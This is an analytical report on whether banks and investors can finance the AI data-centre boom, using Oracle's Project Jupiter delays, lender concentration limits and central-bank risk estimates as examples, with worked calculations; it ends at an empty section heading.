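In October Oracle considered bringing in gas by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) says this would cost about four times as much as pipeline gas, and that Oracle already supplies a site near Salt Lake City by truck. This is a company blog and a weak source, though it credits Bloomberg for the plan. Trucks also would not have solved the permit problem. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as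 wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported on 19 October that the developers had not started building the power plant because they were waiting for the permit.

Oracle also proposed connecting the campus to the local utility, El Paso Electric, but the developers had committed to generating their own power. On 27 October, Doña Ana County commissioners voted 5–0 to authorise a notice of a potential breach of agreements covering industrial revenue bonds (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*). The vote did not establish that anyone had broken the agreements. Local governments commonly use these bonds to give developers a tax break.

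In October, Oracle and its partner proposed a new design for the power plant to help win the permit. They said in a press release that it would cut permitted emissions by about 35% (WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*). Two weeks later, neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would rule on the permit's tight timeline (Searchlight New Mexico, *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*, 2026). On 5 November, the state and the developers were asking to delay the public hearing (KRWG, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*, 2026).

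Oracle may still keep to its schedule, since a pipeline completed in February 2027 could be in time for a 2028 opening. But the developers must first get the permit and then build a very large power plant.

Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle had already pushed back the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. In December 2025 Blue Owl withdrew from talks about an Oracle site in Michigan, partly over possible delays and the terms of the lease and debt, according to Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025). Oracle said its investment talks for the site were on schedule and did not involve Blue Owl.

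### Permits and local opposition

Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of the credit investor Oaktree, told clients that the firm had become extremely cautious about the structure and quality of the assets behind data-centre deals. His concerns were changes in technology, construction delays, obstacles to approval and the supply of power. Oaktree can earn more if other lenders are nervous, but Project Jupiter gives some support to his concerns about approval and power.

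Daniel Sorid, who heads US investment-grade credit strategy at Citi, said in Citi's *How Does Debt Demand Affect AI Investors?* (2026) that data-centre projects carry risks investment-grade investors don't usually focus on, such as construction and unfamiliar lease structures. An investor used to judging a company's accounts may have nobody who can judge whether a gas pipeline will be ready on time.

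Local opposition makes permits harder to predict. Lawmakers and community groups objected to Project Jupiter's projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). The design proposed in October would cut those emissions by more than 3 million tons, but opponents may also object to a project's water use or its effect on electricity bills.

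At the end of August, Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, reported that opposition to data centres was not slowing the biggest bank lenders but was making them rethink how they managed the risk. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites a count by CNBC.

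Because of these measures, a developer that still needs a permit could lose the whole project, but a finished data centre could become more valuable if new rules stop competitors from building nearby. The votes therefore give investors a stronger reason to refuse construction loans than to refuse bonds on completed buildings.

### Remote sites and ageing chips

KKR, a large private-equity and credit firm, was avoiding data centres in remote areas, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. It feared they would be hard to put to another use when their leases ended. Unlike a warehouse near a city, which may suit many tenants, a campus in the desert may be worth little without a customer for several hundred megawatts of computing.

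How much this matters depends on how much debt is left when the lease ends. Suppose a project company borrows $1bn against a 15-year lease. If it repays $40m of the principal each year, it will still owe $400m at the end and must find a new tenant or a buyer. If it repays about $67m a year, it will owe nothing, and the lenders won't depend on the building having another use. The faster schedule adds about $27m a year to repayments, which the rent may not cover. It also does little for lenders if the tenant leaves in the third year, when most of the debt is still unpaid.

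A firm that invested equity may be counting on selling the site for a good price, so it could lose out even if the lenders are fully repaid. KKR invests in both debt and equity, so its reluctance doesn't necessarily mean it thinks lenders would lose money.

Chips lose value much faster than buildings. This matters most to lenders who finance the chips themselves, but a building designed for one generation of chips may also need expensive new cooling or power equipment for the next. Suppose a company buys chips for $1.25bn, borrows $1bn of that and repays $200m a year:

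| End of year | Debt left | Chips' value if it falls 30% a year | Chips' value if it falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800m | $875m | $750m |
| 2 | $600m | $613m | $450m |
| 3 | $400m | $429m | $270m |
| 4 | $200m | $300m | $162m |

If the chips lost 30% of their value each year, the lenders could always recover the debt by selling them, but at 40% a sale after two years would leave the lenders $150m short. They could avoid that shortfall by requiring repayments of $250m in the first year and $300m in the second, if the chips earned enough to cover them.

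Lenders may not know how much the chips are earning. *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets*, an opinion article by Holovach (2026), argues that lenders can't see what the chips they finance produce, and proposes reporting standards modelled on the energy industry's. Regular figures on use and income would let lenders notice a problem before the borrower missed a payment, but the chips would still lose value if a better one came out.

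### Carlyle and Impax

Carlyle, another large private-equity and credit firm, had turned down several recent deals because it was being selective and wanted a diversified portfolio, according to the people who described KKR's position. This is a weaker criticism of data centres than KKR's, because a firm that already owns many of them could refuse a sound deal on these grounds.

Impax Asset Management held less data-centre debt than its benchmark, the standard portfolio it measures itself against. Tony Trzcinka, the bond manager who had described the debts as closely linked, spoke on the record for Impax, as Panossian did for Oaktree. The reports about KKR and Carlyle rely on unnamed sources. None of the four firms was reported to have stopped investing in data centres altogether.

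### What a better contract can fix

Lenders have good answers to some of these objections. A hyperscaler that signs a 15-year lease without an exit clause is a much safer source of repayment than a neocloud whose customer can leave after three months. As long as few data centres stand empty, lenders who lose a tenant also have a good chance of finding another. But vacancy may not stay as low as it is in 2026 once many of the buildings under construction open in 2028, as planned. And even when space near cities is scarce, a remote campus might not attract another tenant.

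On 31 August, before Oracle's notice became public, Sorid said he saw "some strains, but not really cracks" in the market. He was speaking mainly about the investment-grade market, where borrowers are stronger than many of the projects whose loans banks were struggling to sell.

A long lease can also hurt the borrower if it fixes the rent. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, said the highest-rated data-centre bonds yielded less than 5% in early 2026 and almost 7% by October. At those rates, annual interest on $1bn of debt rises from about $50m to about $70m. A project with $65m a year left after running costs could have paid the interest at the earlier rate but not at the later one, even if its tenant paid all the rent. A clause that raises the rent with interest rates would help, if the tenant agreed to it.

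Investors' objection to exit rights is the easiest to deal with. Lenders can require the tenant to wait a year before leaving, or to pay off the debt if it leaves. They can also ask for a completion guarantee, in which a financially strong company promises to finish the building or repay the loan. The tenant or guarantor will want something in return, such as a lower rent or a fee, so making the debt safer may reduce the developer's profit.

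Reserves can cover a short delay. At an assumed interest rate of 7%, a fully drawn $18bn loan accrues $105m of interest a month. The pipeline in New Mexico was delayed by about five and a half months, from 15 August to 1 February, according to Nexithon Technologies. A reserve for a delay of that length would need almost $580m, nearly a fifth of Blue Owl's equity. A reserve for a two-year delay would need $2.5bn, and few developers could afford to leave that much cash idle.

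A contract between a lender and a developer can set who pays if a state rejects a pipeline or voters block a building, but it can't prevent either. If a hyperscaler agrees to repay the loan whatever stops the project, the lenders have little reason to worry about permits, though they then depend on one of the few companies that already back much of this debt. If no financially strong company will make that promise, investors who doubt the site can ask for a higher yield or refuse to buy the loan, and the bank may have to keep it until the project has its power and permits.

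## Whether investors can hold the debt still to come

A firm lease and a finished building make data-centre debt safer, but banks still need investors to buy it. In October Bloomberg wrote that the AI build-out would need trillions of dollars more debt over the next few years. It described a growing gap between what technology executives thought they could raise, what financial institutions said they could provide and what asset managers were willing to hold. The reporters were giving their own summary of the market and did not attribute the total to any forecaster.

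### Roberts's warning

Tucker Roberts, an investment-grade credit analyst at Citadel Securities, made a narrower argument in the same article. Roberts said that, with so much debt on the way, the difficulty may at some point become finding buyers for it rather than investment-grade companies to support it, because buyers would have to take on more risk that all depends on the same few companies.

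Roberts expects that most of the debt neoclouds still have to raise will need support from a hyperscaler or a chipmaker. That support could be a guarantee, a long contract or just a belief in the market that the stronger company would step in if a project got into trouble. Few companies are strong enough to provide it, so an investor with supported loans on ten buildings may still depend on two or three companies.

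Those companies also borrow for themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had sold more than $300bn of bonds since the start of 2025, and that Nvidia had sold $25bn in June, its first bond sale in five years. Investors who bought these bonds already depended on the same companies for repayment before anyone offered them a data-centre loan.

### How a cap on one company works

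Many investment funds cap the share of their money that can depend on any one company. For each supporter:

room for more debt = fund size × cap − debt already held that depends on the company

Suppose a $10bn fund can hold at most 3% of its assets in debt linked to any one company, which is $300m for Meta. If it already owns $250m of Meta's bonds, it can buy only $50m of the debt for a data centre that Meta supports, even if the fund's manager likes the building and the interest rate and is sure that Meta will pay.

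Two hundred such funds would together manage $2tn and have room for $10bn of Meta's debt. Meta's Hyperion data centre alone needed more than $27bn of debt, so the funds could not hold all the debt from a second project of that size, even if each took as much as it could.

The 3% is only an illustration, since Roberts gave no figure, and a small change in it makes a large difference. If the fund raised its cap to 4%, its room for more Meta bonds would triple, from $50m to $150m. If clients instead withdrew $1bn and the manager sold none of the Meta bonds, the 3% cap would fall to $270m and the room to $20m.

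It also matters how the manager counts supported debt. A manager who treats each project company as a separate borrower could put $300m into each of two Meta-backed data centres, while one who counts them all as Meta has $50m for the two together. The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere* reports that credit analysts now separate AI-linked debt from other debt across markets, which suggests that more investors are looking beyond the named borrower. Felicity Juckes of TwentyFour Asset Management told Bloomberg that people were becoming more aware of how concentrated they were in the sector, and that investors would get choosier. Neither source gives managers' caps, so it is hard to say how many funds are close to them.

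### How much support the strong companies have given

The rating agency Moody's has counted the AI-related commitments that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle keep off their balance sheets. According to 杨, in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*, the total was about $2.8tn, eight times the $350bn of 2023. All three parts of it had grown quickly:

| Commitment | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
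|---|---|---|
| Leases on data centres not yet built | $662bn | Over $1tn |
| Contracts to buy goods and services | $528bn | $1.57tn |
| Guarantees | $51bn | $137bn |

In November, the Federal Reserve published a count of more than $3tn at a slightly larger group, which also includes Broadcom and Nvidia (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

Much of this is not credit support. Lenders to a data centre can rely on guarantees and leases, but a contract to buy chips or electricity may give them no protection. A long contract to buy computing power from a neocloud can, however, help the neocloud borrow. Moody's notes that some of the commitments will never turn into cash payments.

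The totals also add up payments that may be many years away, and the Fed warns that they are "not directly comparable" with debt. At an interest rate of 7%, $1tn of rent paid in equal amounts over 15 years is worth about $607bn today, so the landlords could not borrow more than that against it even if every dollar of rent went to their lenders.

S&P thinks hyperscalers are probably backing more AI-linked debt than is publicly known. According to Wallstreetcn, Mark Habib, who heads digital infrastructure at S&P, was referring to implicit guarantees for data-centre construction and smaller AI companies. S&P had no estimate of their size. Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, reported on 19 October that the agency saw no need to change any ratings at present. Habib said its view of the ratings could change if the hyperscalers' spending came to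 look unsustainable, for instance because fierce competition was slowing their revenue growth.

Ma reported that eleven days later, S&P lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about capital spending. A negative outlook means a downgrade has become more likely. If S&P downgrades Meta, investors who hold both its bonds and the debt of projects it supports could lose on all of them at once, much as lenders to Project Jupiter did when S&P downgraded Oracle.

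A cap is harder to apply when support for the debt is hidden. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that the lack of transparency "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because it is hard to know who bears the risk. A careful manager who can't tell how much of a fund depends on Meta may stop buying well before the fund reaches a 3% cap.

### Buyers who expect lower prices

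Some investors have room for more of this debt but still don't buy it. John Yovanovic, who helps run leveraged finance at MetLife Investment Management, told Bloomberg that banks and borrowers had openly said they did not mind paying a higher yield on the next deal, or that this would lower the price of bonds investors had already bought. Few investors wanted to buy first, because bonds might offer a good return over their whole life and still be likely to fall below par soon after the sale.

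For example, an investor buys $100m of a ten-year bond at par with a 7% interest rate. Three months later the borrower needs more money and has to offer 7.5%. The first bond is now worth about $96.6m, so the investor has lost roughly half a year's interest. Keeping the money in cash at 4% would have meant giving up only $750,000 in interest. So waiting is better if the chance of such a rise is more than about one in five.

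If enough investors reason this way, the borrower has to offer 7.5% immediately, and those who expected a higher yield turn out to be right. Investors will probably stop waiting once the yield is high enough that they think it is as likely to fall as to rise, but more borrowing plans can make them wait again.

Matt Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, wrote in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that Invesco was keeping clients' cash in reserve because it expected AI debt to become cheaper as borrowers competed for capital. He thought the yields could be "a generational opportunity". The article may be partly an attempt to talk prices down, since Invesco would gain from buying at lower prices. But an investor who is waiting for a better price still has money and room to buy.

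A bank trying to sell a loan in October would have had trouble telling a fund that was waiting for a higher yield from one that had reached its own limit, since neither made a bid. The waiting fund would buy once the yield was high enough, but the full one would have to change its rules first.

### What the forecasts count

Forecasts for the AI build-out range from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $8tn, mainly because they measure different things. Diameter Capital Partners, a credit investor, told its own investors that it doubted the technology industry's belief that unlimited debt would be available for a $5.5tn build-out. That figure is the total cost, including what companies will pay for out of their profits. The largest figure, $8.5tn, is the revenue that the research firm Gartner thinks data-centre owners must earn by the end of the decade to justify their investments.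 Ma says they are likely to earn $3.6tn from AI.

| Forecaster | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities | Over $500bn | To 2028 | Debt to buy AI chips |
| Bank of America | $1.2tn | 2027 | Hyperscalers' capital spending |
| Bank of America | $180bn | 2027 | The part their operations won't cover |
| Invesco | About $200bn | 2027 | The same shortfall |
| S&P | Over $7tn | 2025–2030 | AI capital spending by six hyperscalers |

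*美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆，科技股真正的解压窗口要等到明年* (卜, 2026) gives Bank of America forecasts that hyperscalers will spend $1.2tn in 2027 and that cash from their operations will fall $180bn short of this. Operations would then pay for 85% of the spending, so it is misleading to treat spending as borrowing. By late October 2026, hyperscalers had raised $182bn in debt and $89bn in new shares that year, a total of $271bn. On these figures, they would need less new outside money in 2027 than they had already raised in 2026, though they would also have to refinance maturing bonds.

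Brill expects the shortfall to peak in 2027 and disappear by 2029, so hyperscalers could start borrowing less in 2028. This relies on a forecast that their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling in three years. If earnings grew half as fast, they would rise by about 50%, and the heavy borrowing would probably last longer.

Even so, a shortfall of around $200bn a year doesn't add up to trillions within a few years. If Bloomberg's total is right, project companies, neoclouds and companies that buy chips to lease out will have to do most of the borrowing. These are the borrowers that need support, so the forecasts fit Roberts's warning better than a general fear that hyperscalers will borrow too much in their own names.

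Totals for the debt already sold differ for similar reasons. Brill's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle come to about $229bn in 2026, including bonds in foreign currencies. The Fed's total is larger because it includes many other borrowers. It counts more than $680bn of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023.

These sums look manageable next to the whole bond market. American companies issued $1.9tn of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, according to SIFMA, a trade group, in figures cited by Brill. That is a pace of about $2.9tn a year. Citadel Securities' $500bn, spread evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2028, would come to roughly $200bn a year, or 7% of that. But the firm's Jeff Eason expects chipmakers alone to issue more than $250bn in 2028, so the pressure would be greatest at the end of the period. Much ordinary issuance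 also replaces maturing bonds, so investors can buy it with the money they are repaid. To buy most of the chip debt, they would need new money or would have to sell something else.

杨 reported that Eason's team expects the chip debt to last only three to five years, to match the useful life of the chips. Bonds that short would repay investors quickly and free room under their caps.

Eason also estimates that $500bn would be more than 5% of Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade bonds, which implies that the index would be worth a little under $10tn. If every investor in a $10tn market capped holdings linked to any one company at 3%, together they could hold $300bn linked to each company, or $1.5tn linked to five. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1tn of public debt for advanced computing is already outstanding. Some of that is junk-rated or depends on other companies, so it can't be compared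 exactly with the $1.5tn limit, but the figures suggest that these investors could not hold another $2tn tied to the same five companies. A 5% cap would raise the limit to $2.5tn and leave room for much more of the new debt. Investors outside this market, such as private-credit funds and foreign insurers, could also hold some.

### The case that there is enough capital

The argument that investors can hold the debt starts with how little extra yield they were demanding from ordinary companies. If investors were running out of money, those companies would have had to pay more too. At the end of November, Brill put the average spread on investment-grade bonds, the extra yield over US government debt, at a little under 0.8 percentage points. The Fed also found that these spreads had changed little since its previous report and were below their long-term median, according to Yicai (2026), in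 *美联储重磅报告*.

KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* describes investors who are cautious about AI-related companies but bid actively for the bonds of banks and industrial firms. This is evidence against a general shortage of capital. It also fits Roberts's warning quite well, because investors who already own a lot of AI debt have good reason to bid harder for other bonds.

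Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, went further than the colleagues who had called capital ample for strong borrowers, arguing in a report of 29 October that investors were overlooking technology bonds. The bonds' returns relative to the whole investment-grade market had fallen to a 30-year low, and the long-term bonds of companies such as Meta, Amazon and Nvidia yielded between 6% and 8%. Bank of America earns fees when companies sell bonds, so it gains if investors agree with him. But the yields are publicly recorded, and many pension funds and insurers choose bonds by total yield. Brill says the total yield on investment-grade debt was near the 80th percentile of the past decade.

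The large deals of late October are better evidence than an analyst's opinion because investors committed money. SpaceX's deal is the most striking. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that on 6 October the Financial Times described early talks about borrowing some $40bn to buy Nvidia chips, with completion expected in 2027. By 2 November Elon Musk had said that SpaceX had closed $40bn of debt financing. If this was the same deal, it closed in weeks instead of months, in a market that was thought to be bad. But the plan included about $10bn of bank loans, so a quarter of the money may have come from lenders that were themselves trying to free up capacity to lend.

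Ma said Microsoft had borrowed $25bn. Four weeks later, Brill wrote that Microsoft was the only major hyperscaler not to have issued debt in 2026. The two may be counting different kinds of borrowing, but the conflict makes the $25bn weak evidence of demand for bonds.

New equity reduces the amount of debt that bond investors have to hold. Meta announced plans to raise $95bn by selling shares, more than half of the shortfall that Bank of America forecasts for all the hyperscalers in 2027. The hyperscalers had also cut share buybacks to about $14bn a year, from $105bn in 2024, which left them another $91bn a year to spend. If Meta sells shares instead of bonds, the fund in the earlier example still has $50m of room for the debt of a data centre that Meta supports.

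Meta's own explanation was less reassuring, because it showed that one of the strongest borrowers in the world was planning for a shortage of capital. A committee of its board wrote that the company should raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". The committee was arguing for acting early, and Meta had an interest in making a large share sale sound prudent.

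Weaker companies found equity harder to raise. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30bn to $20bn after securing about $11bn, according to press reports that Ma cites. Bloomberg reported that share offerings by three AI-infrastructure companies, Elice, Firmus Grid and Nscale, had also run into trouble. Equity was therefore most available to the companies that could already borrow most easily.

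In *US MARKET CALL*, the market strategist Ed Yardeni (2026) argued on 17 October that bond investors were allocating capital well by charging more to riskier borrowers such as CoreWeave and Oracle. On this view, a developer with a poor tenant should struggle to borrow, and the money should go to a better project. Less than two weeks later, though, Yardeni was asking whether there was enough capital to finance everyone's plans.

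### Today's price or any price

Whether the debt exceeds what investors will hold depends on the yield. Suppose borrowers want to sell $100bn of debt that depends on one supporter, and investors' caps leave room for $80bn:

| Yield | Investors want | Caps allow | Investors buy | Left unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $40bn | $80bn | $40bn | $60bn |
| 7% | $65bn | $80bn | $65bn | $35bn |
| 8% | $90bn | $80bn | $80bn | $20bn |
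| 9% | $110bn | $80bn | $80bn | $20bn |

At a yield of 6% or 7%, some debt goes unsold because investors find it too expensive, and borrowers can sell more by offering a higher yield. From 8%, the caps leave $20bn unsold however high the yield, until managers raise them, new investors arrive or another company supports some of the debt.

The rent also limits the interest rate borrowers can offer. If these projects could afford no more than 7%, borrowers would sell $65bn of debt and never reach the caps. For the remaining $35bn, developers would cancel or delay the projects, or the banks that had already lent the money would keep the loans.

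The trouble in the autumn of 2026 mostly looks like a disagreement about price. Volta's $5bn loan sold once its yield rose above 11%, and Invesco was waiting for cheaper bonds. Borrowers' costs in the market for securitised data-centre debt had risen by about two percentage points since the start of the year. Companies had issued about $22bn of this debt in 2026, barely matching the same period of 2025. Carolyn Campbell of Morgan Stanley thought such bonds would be much harder to issue if borrowing costs got close to 8%, which suggests that borrowers were nearing the most they could pay. Sales might also have been flat because buyers already held as much of this debt as they could, but that would not explain why 8% would be a problem for issuers.

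There is much less evidence that investors would refuse the debt however high the yield. The nearest example is Carlyle, which turned down deals partly to keep its portfolio diversified, but the reports don't show that it had reached a fixed cap or would still have refused at a higher return. Roberts was also describing a problem that may come later, when the same companies have backed far more debt than they had by October.

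A pension fund's trustees can raise its caps over time, and an asset manager can start a specialist data-centre fund that accepts the concentration. Eason thinks chip debt could become a standard part of the investment-grade market, which would make it easier for funds to hold. But trustees may meet only a few times a year, and a new fund has to find clients before it can buy. A bank that needs to place a construction loan within five months may reach its own limit before the new buyers are ready.

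## What follows for banks, borrowers and regulators

When banks can't pass on their loans, they charge the next borrower a higher interest rate or lend it less. By October 2026 top-rated data-centre bonds yielded nearly 7%, about two percentage points more than at the start of the year, and at least 18 riskier financings had double-digit yields.

### What two percentage points cost

Two extra percentage points of interest on a $5bn facility cost $100m a year. A developer whose lease already fixes the rent usually can't recover this, so lenders lend less against the same rent.

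Suppose a project has $300m a year left after running costs, and its lenders want that income to be at least 1.2 times the interest. The project can then pay up to $250m in interest, which supports a smaller loan as the rate rises:

| Interest rate | Largest loan | Shortfall on $5bn |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5bn | $0 |
| 6% | $4.17bn | $0.83bn |
| 7% | $3.57bn | $1.43bn |
| 8% | $3.13bn | $1.88bn |
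| 11% | $2.27bn | $2.73bn |

At 7%, the developer has to find another $1.43bn, either from its own funds or from investors who accept more risk and expect a higher return. Repayments of principal would make the loan smaller still.

A developer that has not yet signed a lease can ask for more rent. If the $5bn pays for 400 megawatts of buildings, the extra $100m a year comes to about $21 a month for each kilowatt. Asking rents in Northern Virginia were $190 to $235 per kilowatt a month in the first half of 2025, according to the Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rent would therefore have to rise by about a tenth to cover the extra cost. Average asking rents in the eight main US markets had risen by only 2.5% in the previous six months, but landlords were in a strong position because just 1.6% of space was vacant.

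Borrowers with fixed-rate debt don't pay more until they refinance, but some will need to do so soon. 董's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债* describes companies set up to buy AI chips. These companies hold leases of 15 to 19 years but fund them partly with short bank loans, and are betting that they can refinance between 2028 and 2032 without paying lenders a higher premium than they do now.

Worries about data centres explain only part of the increase in borrowing costs. Armen Panossian of Oaktree told clients that wider spreads meant either that the credit market was near its capacity or that investors were nervous about hidden risks. But the US government was also paying much more to borrow. Its ten-year bonds yielded 5.31% in October, about three-quarters of the yield on a top-rated data-centre bond. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, an August podcast from the Council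 on Foreign Relations, Patterson and Mallaby blamed the rise in government yields mainly on budget deficits, inflation and uncertain policy, though they thought AI companies' bonds were adding to it slightly. If they are right, developers could still face high interest rates after investors stop worrying about data centres.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had suggested that AI companies issue medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones. That might ease the pressure on long-term government bonds, but a project with a 15-year lease would have to refinance sooner and more often.

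### Who feels it first

Neoclouds and independent developers are the most exposed, because they depend on borrowed money and have few other profits to pay the interest with. Elon Musk warned in October that hundreds of neoclouds could fail as new finance became harder to get, Bloomberg reported. He did not list any failing companies, and his company SpaceX was competing with neoclouds for the same lenders' money. But neoclouds were clearly paying more to borrow; Volta, for example, had to offer over 11%.

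The largest hyperscalers can absorb the increase more easily. Patterson and Mallaby note that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon entered the boom with very little debt. In August a Meta bond with about four years to run yielded only 0.41 percentage points more than a comparable government bond, a premium that costs about $20m a year on $5bn. Lenders were much less sure about the distant future, and the premium on Meta's 40-year bond was 1.4 to 1.8 points.

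Hyperscalers are still paying more to borrow than they were a year ago. By late October the average yield on Bloomberg's index of investment-grade technology bonds was about 6%, up 1.4 percentage points in a year. A profitable company can choose to pay that and keep building or to slow down, but a developer may not have that choice if its project no longer covers its interest.

It is less clear whether AI borrowing has made loans more expensive for companies outside the industry. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs warned, according to 董, that the crowding-out of other borrowers could be huge as AI borrowing grew, because AI companies were willing to pay high single-digit rates. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told members of the European Parliament in a letter on 6 November that hyperscalers' bond sales had raised their own borrowing costs in dollars and euros.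 In Europe, the ECB had so far measured only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds, but Lagarde expected much more AI debt, from a wider range of companies.

### Projects that can't find lenders

The clearest case of lenders refusing a named project is a CoreWeave data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Blue Owl tried to syndicate $4bn of debt for it, but lenders declined, according to Powerloom's *The First Fissures*, a newsletter relaying Business Insider's reporting. An executive at one specialist lender said, "We saw it. We passed." This is evidence that the debt sale failed, but it doesn't show that construction was delayed or cancelled, because Blue Owl could have used its own money or found other lenders.

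Bloomberg's October article named no project that a developer had cancelled for lack of finance. That does not rule out such cancellations, because developers rarely announce that they could not raise the money, and a project that never gets a loan may just remain a plan. The documented delays at Oracle's sites had causes other than finance, including a gas pipeline in New Mexico and shortages of labour and materials elsewhere.

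### What large US banks have at risk

Greg Cohen, Cooper Killen and Simon Lau, risk specialists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimated how much large American banks could lose directly, using the detailed loan reports that banks with at least $100bn of assets file with the Federal Reserve. The reports don't identify AI companies, so the three used industry codes to count all business borrowers in software, energy and semiconductors.

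In late 2025 the banks had committed about $450bn to these industries, 13% of all their commitments to businesses, compared with 9% in 2015. Borrowers had drawn about $150bn of it. For the average bank, the drawn loans equalled 9% of Tier 1 capital and the full commitments about 25%. The undrawn credit matters because companies in trouble often draw it before they default.

That 25% figure resembles the Basel limit on lending to one group of connected borrowers, but it covers lending to thousands of companies across three industries. A bank with $40bn of Tier 1 capital would have $10bn of commitments at that level. If borrowers drew the full amount, a fifth of the loans defaulted and the bank lost 40% of the defaulted amount, it would lose $800m, or 2% of its Tier 1 capital.

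Some banks are much more exposed than average. At about a third of the banks, commitments to energy and semiconductor companies alone exceeded 20% of Tier 1 capital. About $50bn of the commitments to software companies went to borrowers rated B or lower, well below investment grade.

The method overstates the risk by counting electricity companies and software firms that have little to do with AI, but understates it by leaving property loans, including those that pay for data centres, out of the $450bn. The Chicago Fed says banks' data-centre lending is not material relative to their capital, but acknowledges that its data are too limited to give a percentage.

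The figures also predate much of the lending that bankers were trying to pass on in 2026. The Chicago Fed cites an estimate that banks lent $14.9bn for data centres in the year to September 2025. Project Jupiter's $18bn loan, made a few months later, exceeded that total, though some of the money came from banks outside the United States. The study is therefore a good guide to how strong the banks were when the boom accelerated, but not to what they held a year later.

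### Lending to the funds that buy the loans

The $450bn also excludes the AI risk that banks carry through their loans to investment funds. If a bank sells a loan to a private-credit fund and lends the fund part of the purchase price, the risk can return to the bank, as it can with an SRT.

Suppose the bank sells a $500m loan at par. The fund pays with $200m of its investors' money and $300m borrowed from the same bank. If the project fails and the fund has no other assets, the losses depend on how much the lenders recover:

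| Share of the loan recovered | Bank's loss if it had kept the loan | Fund investors' loss | Bank's loss after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| 60% | $200m | $200m | $0 |
| 40% | $300m | $200m | $100m |
| 20% | $400m | $200m | $200m |

The sale protects the bank because the fund's investors bear the first $200m of losses. A fund with many unrelated loans would protect it better, since the healthy loans could help repay the $300m.

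The sale also creates less lending room than it seems to. The bank no longer has $500m at risk on the building, but it has a new $300m loan that may depend on the same rent. Its data-centre limit will show $500m of free room if the bank counts the new loan under its limit for investment funds, but only $200m if the bank traces the money to the building.

The Chicago Fed says large banks probably have more AI exposure of this kind, but that regulatory data make it hard to measure. The ECB studied part of the problem earlier in 2026 by simulating a severe shock to global private-credit markets. It found "limited" direct losses for euro-area financial institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The Catalan newspaper Ara adds that euro-area banks had much less at risk in private credit than they once had in American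 subprime mortgages. But the ECB warned that private credit could cause more serious losses if these exposures grew quickly and AI companies earned less than expected.

### The Bank of England's $4tn

On 26 November the Bank of England estimated hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4tn. The total combines debt the companies have already issued with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

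The $4tn is therefore an estimate of what six companies owe, have promised to pay or might have to pay, rather than of bank lending or likely losses. Like the Moody's total, it includes leases and guarantees that protect lenders.

In September the Bank of England estimated that the debt financing AI investment worldwide had doubled in a year to $450bn, according to *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026). This is smaller than the Bank's other figure and closer to the amount actually borrowed. The Chicago Fed's figure is also $450bn, but only by coincidence, since it covers American banks' commitments to three whole industries, including money not yet drawn.

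The Bank of England's committee for financial stability called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on its own money, which makes it hard for a lender to tell how strong demand would be without it.

At the same time, the Bank was proposing to reduce the capital that British banks must hold. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that this could let them lend up to £175bn more, across all kinds of lending. The effect on data-centre loans would depend on what was limiting each bank's lending. If a bank's capital ratio fell from 12% to 11%, the $156m behind a $1bn construction loan could support about $1.09bn. A bank that had reached its limit for one tenant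 would gain no room to lend more against that tenant. If it paid the spare capital out to shareholders, its Tier 1 capital would fall, and so would its limit for connected borrowers, which is 25% of that capital.

### The European Central Bank's warning

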